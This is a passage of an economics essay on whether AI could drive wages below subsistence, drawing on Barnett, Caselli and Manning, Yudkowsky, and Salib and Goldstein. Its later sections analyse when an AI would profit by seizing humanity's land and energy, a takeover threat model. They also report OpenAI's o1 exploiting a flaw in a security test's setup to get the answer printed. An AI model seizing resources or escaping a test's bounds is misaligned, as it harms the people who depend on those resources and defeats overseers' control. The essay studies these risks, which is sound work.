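| Tenants at first | $8,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 |
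| Tenants, rent triples | $8,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Tenants, energy and fertiliser triple | $8,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Owners, energy and fertiliser triple | $8,000 | $3,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

The tenants lose their living because machines can do something more valuable with the land. The tenants are as good at farming as before, the soil is the same, and the neighbours still want their vegetables. They could charge more for their food if other farms also closed, but only as long as the neighbours could pay.

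Owners are much safer. They can refuse the company's $3,000, and if it offers $10,000, they can take the money and buy food instead. A tax on the land's market value would weaken their position, though, because the tax would rise with the company's offers.

Machines may not need farmland. Solar panels and data centres require neither good soil nor rain, so their owners could put them in deserts or at sea. That would ease competition for land more than competition for energy. A farm hundreds of miles from the nearest data centre may still pay more for fuel and fertiliser if demand from data centres raises the price of gas.

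### A job that pays less than a living

The farm also affects what wage the family will accept. If the two adults work 4,000 hours a year between them, $6,000 comes to $1.50 an hour. Their subsistence wage, the lowest they can survive on, is $1.25.

Suppose an AI would pay the family up to $1.10 an hour to sweep its server rooms, which is what the computing time they save it is worth after overhead. They turn it down because the farm pays better. When the rent triples, the farm brings in only $1 an hour, so they take the sweeping job. Both sides gain, as the theory of comparative advantage implies. But 4,000 hours of sweeping pays at most $4,400, and the family still needs $5,000.

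They could make up the difference by working about 550 more hours. But if the AI paid only 50 cents, they would have to work 10,000 hours a year, or about 96 hours a week each.

Self-provision therefore sets a floor under wages, because nobody with a choice will work for less than they could earn by working for themselves. That floor is above subsistence only while people can get land, energy and tools cheaply enough. A family with no farm and no savings might have to accept 50 cents. Employers also don't have to hire anyone at the floor wage. At the original rent, the AI and the farming family would not trade, and the family would live on its harvest.

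### Why wages could fall below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, argues that competition from machines could do this to everyone who lives on wages. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output,

*Y* = *AL*ᵃ*K*ᵇ*W*ᶜ,

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land or any other input that investment can't increase. The exponents are positive and add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, which is

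*aAL*ᵃ⁻¹*K*ᵇ*W*ᶜ.

Because *a* is less than 1, adding labour lowers the wage. An AI that can do any human job counts as labour in this formula, so building more AIs also lowers the wage.

How far wages fall depends on what else grows. Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1 (these are illustrative numbers, not Barnett's). If AI multiplies the labour supply by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall by about 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by only about 21%, because each worker has as many tools as before but less land. Even a thousandfold increase in both would only halve wages, and doubling *A* would restore them.

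Wages would fall much more if land mattered more to production. With exponents of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital would cut wages by about 87%, and technology would have to improve about eightfold to offset this. Land and other natural resources earn a fairly small share of income today, which suggests the milder case is more realistic, but their share could rise if they became the main limit on production.

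Barnett sees a danger in the near future if AIs multiply faster than the physical capital they work with. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be an enormous job. But AIs could help build railways and make discoveries that raise *A*, so he thinks wages could well rise for many years.

In the long run he is more pessimistic, because he thinks technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more AIs and more capital would compete for the same land and energy. Population growth similarly kept wages near subsistence before the Industrial Revolution.

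Starvation used to limit how far wages could fall. When wages fell below subsistence, workers died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. Machines that can replace people remove this limit, because wages can then fall to the cost of running a machine. If a machine can do a day's work on 1 kilowatt-hour of energy, and keeping a person alive for a day takes 10, competition could push the daily wage down to a tenth of what the person needs.

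Barnett guesses there is about a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. These guesses allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AI with management. They don't come from the formula, which has no dates in it.

### What a fixed supply of land changes

Caselli and Manning (2017) are more optimistic in *Robot Arithmetic*. They prove that better technology must raise the real wage of at least one type of worker if markets are competitive, the interest rate stays the same, and doubling all inputs doubles output. If workers can move freely between occupations, they all gain. Average wages also rise as long as the goods firms invest in, such as machinery, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods.

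One way to understand the proof is that people who gain nothing from a new technology can keep using the old one, like the workers in Restrepo's no-AGI zone. They can do this only if they can still get the old inputs at the old prices. In Caselli and Manning's model, firms can always make more capital, and labour is the only input in fixed supply. They point out that if another fixed input became important, such as a rare earth needed to build robots, the gains could go to someone else. Barnett's land is such an input.

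The interest rate matters for a similar reason. If investors could earn 20% by building data centres, a farmer who used to borrow at 5% to buy a $2,000 pump might have to pay $400 a year in interest instead of $100. Caselli and Manning show that a higher interest rate can reduce real wages. They also compare economies that have already adjusted to their technology, so their results don't rule out a few bad decades during the adjustment.

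### Would so rich an economy let people go hungry?

Replying to Barnett on an internet forum, one critic agrees that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a good wage, but argues that AI is a tool and should count as capital rather than labour. In the formula, more capital raises wages. Power looms replaced weavers and trains replaced wagon drivers, yet wages rose throughout the industrial age.

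Calling AI capital doesn't settle much, however. A power loom raised the value of the worker who operated it, but an automatic telephone exchange, which the critic also mentions, needed no operator. AI will raise wages as other capital has if it still needs people for part of the work, but Barnett's argument is about AI that doesn't need them. The critic argues more convincingly that AI won't replace people everywhere at once, because licensing rules or customers who want to deal with a person will preserve some jobs for a long time.

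The critic also finds it absurd that an economy could produce so much while everyone starved. But the customers could be the owners of machines, or AIs that own property. An AI looking for prime numbers, for example, would buy chips and electricity from other machines, and that trade could grow without anyone producing food. Such an economy would be strange, but Barnett's formula doesn't rule it out.

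The critic argues that by the time technology reaches its limits, people would be so rich that worrying about wages makes no sense. That is a good answer to Barnett's long-run argument if people own a share of the wealth, but a rich economy doesn't by itself make someone who owns nothing rich. The critic assumes that people would be owners, moving up from doing the work to managing AIs and finally to something like a board of directors for the world.

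Barnett is also broadly optimistic about how people would live. Near the end of his article, he says they could live comfortably on investments, government welfare and charity. He and the critic therefore disagree more about wages than about living standards, and both assume people will keep either their property or the support of property owners.

### Taking instead of trading

So far, the machines or their owners have paid for whatever they wanted. A strong enough party could take people's land and energy without paying.

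In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Yudkowsky argues that AIs far more capable than humans wouldn't leave the Earth alone just because the solar system has plenty of room. If they surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up about 0.000000045% of the Sun's output. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. Likewise, an AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to give up even a tiny amount of sunlight.

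Yudkowsky doubts that people could pay for the sunlight. He compares it to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Arnault might value the biscuit at more than that, but he won't pay $77 if he can get one for less elsewhere. Likewise, people would have to use the sunlight to produce more of what the AI wants than the AI could produce with it, which Yudkowsky thinks would be odd. He notes that Ricardo's result didn't save horses from the glue factory when cars arrived, and didn't guarantee Native Americans their land.

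*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* accepts these claims but gives a different explanation. Ricardo's countries can refuse to trade and live on their own, which means that they own themselves, but horses never had that choice. If England had conquered Portugal and ordered its people to make wine, dividing the work efficiently would still have made sense, but the result might have been terrible for the Portuguese. The essay argues that in this version of the model, their alternative to taking part is death rather than self-sufficiency.

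Yudkowsky says the theory of comparative advantage assumes that everyone's labour will continue to exist, even though feeding a horse may cost more than its work is worth. A horse that owned its pasture could have lived on grass without earning anything. But somebody could still take the pasture, which is the problem raised in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*.

Whether an AI would do better by taking people's resources than by trading depends partly on how much it would lose in the conflict. Suppose it could gain 100 a year by using people's land and energy itself, and gains 3 a year from trading with them. It does better by taking if it would lose less than 97 a year in the conflict. Without the trade, that threshold would be 100, so trade gives people hardly any protection in this example. If the trade were worth 60 a year, the AI would leave people alone unless it would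 lose less than 40 a year by taking everything.

Salib and Goldstein accept much of this. They write that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production, and that legal rights for AIs would do little good once people had no comparative advantage left. People would therefore need their fallback just when the AI had lost its economic reason to respect it. In a footnote, they suggest that people might install a system that would destroy resources the AI valued if the AI took over. This would make a takeover less profitable, but setting the system off by accident could destroy things that people also need to live.

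Yudkowsky's argument is strong against the claim that a big solar system makes people safe, but it doesn't show that an AI will want all the sunlight or be able to take it. He argues separately that an AI will want all of it, because companies will keep replacing undemanding AIs with ones that pursue their goals harder. His example is OpenAI's model o1. During a computer security test, the program o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and got it to print the answer. This is evidence of persistence at a set task, but it is far from evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy.

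He also points out that an AI that wanted to keep people alive would need few resources to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food takes far more sunlight, because crops store only a small part of what falls on them, but an AI that collected most of the Sun's output would still need only a small share of its energy for this.

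### Owning the land, owning the machines, or getting a cheque

The tenant family had $4,000 left after its rent tripled and needed $5,000. It could avoid this shortfall in several ways, which don't all protect it against the same risks.

The family would have $7,000 if it owned the farm. Secure title lets owners keep using their land, however much machines would pay for it. It does much less for people in city flats and doesn't stop energy prices from rising.

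Shares in AI companies would give the family an income that tends to rise when machines become more profitable, which is also when they bid up rents. If a $500 dividend tripled along with the rent, the family would have $5,500. The family could use that money to outbid a data centre for the land that grows its food. But a family has to get the shares before they become too expensive, and keep them.

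Public payments can reach people who own nothing. A payment of $1,000 a year would bring the family up to exactly $5,000, but the next rent rise would put it in trouble again unless the payment rose with the cost of food, rent and energy. Governments would also have to fund the payments, and a tax on land rents would suit Barnett's scenario because landowners gain as wages fall and taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it.

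| | What it protects | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure ownership of land | The ability to live and produce on it | Higher energy prices, land taxes, people who own none |
| Shares in AI income | Buying power as machines get richer | Unequal ownership, a change in shareholders' rights |
| Public payments | People without property | Prices that outrun the payments, a change of government policy |
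| Limits on data centres' use of land and energy | The prices that people pay for both | Lost output, data centres that move abroad |

Promises to share AI income have already changed. OpenAI once limited how much its investors could earn and promised anything above the limit to its non-profit parent, for everyone's benefit, but it has since dropped the limit. A government that gets most of its revenue from machines may also become less responsive to its citizens, as has happened in some countries that depend on oil revenue.

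Barnett warns that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that this would be much more dangerous if they couldn't earn a living from wages. Shares have value only while companies and courts honour them, and public payments last only while a government can collect taxes and chooses to pay. A family on its own land, with its own solar panels and seed, depends less on other people's promises from day to day, but it still needs protection from anyone strong enough to drive it off.
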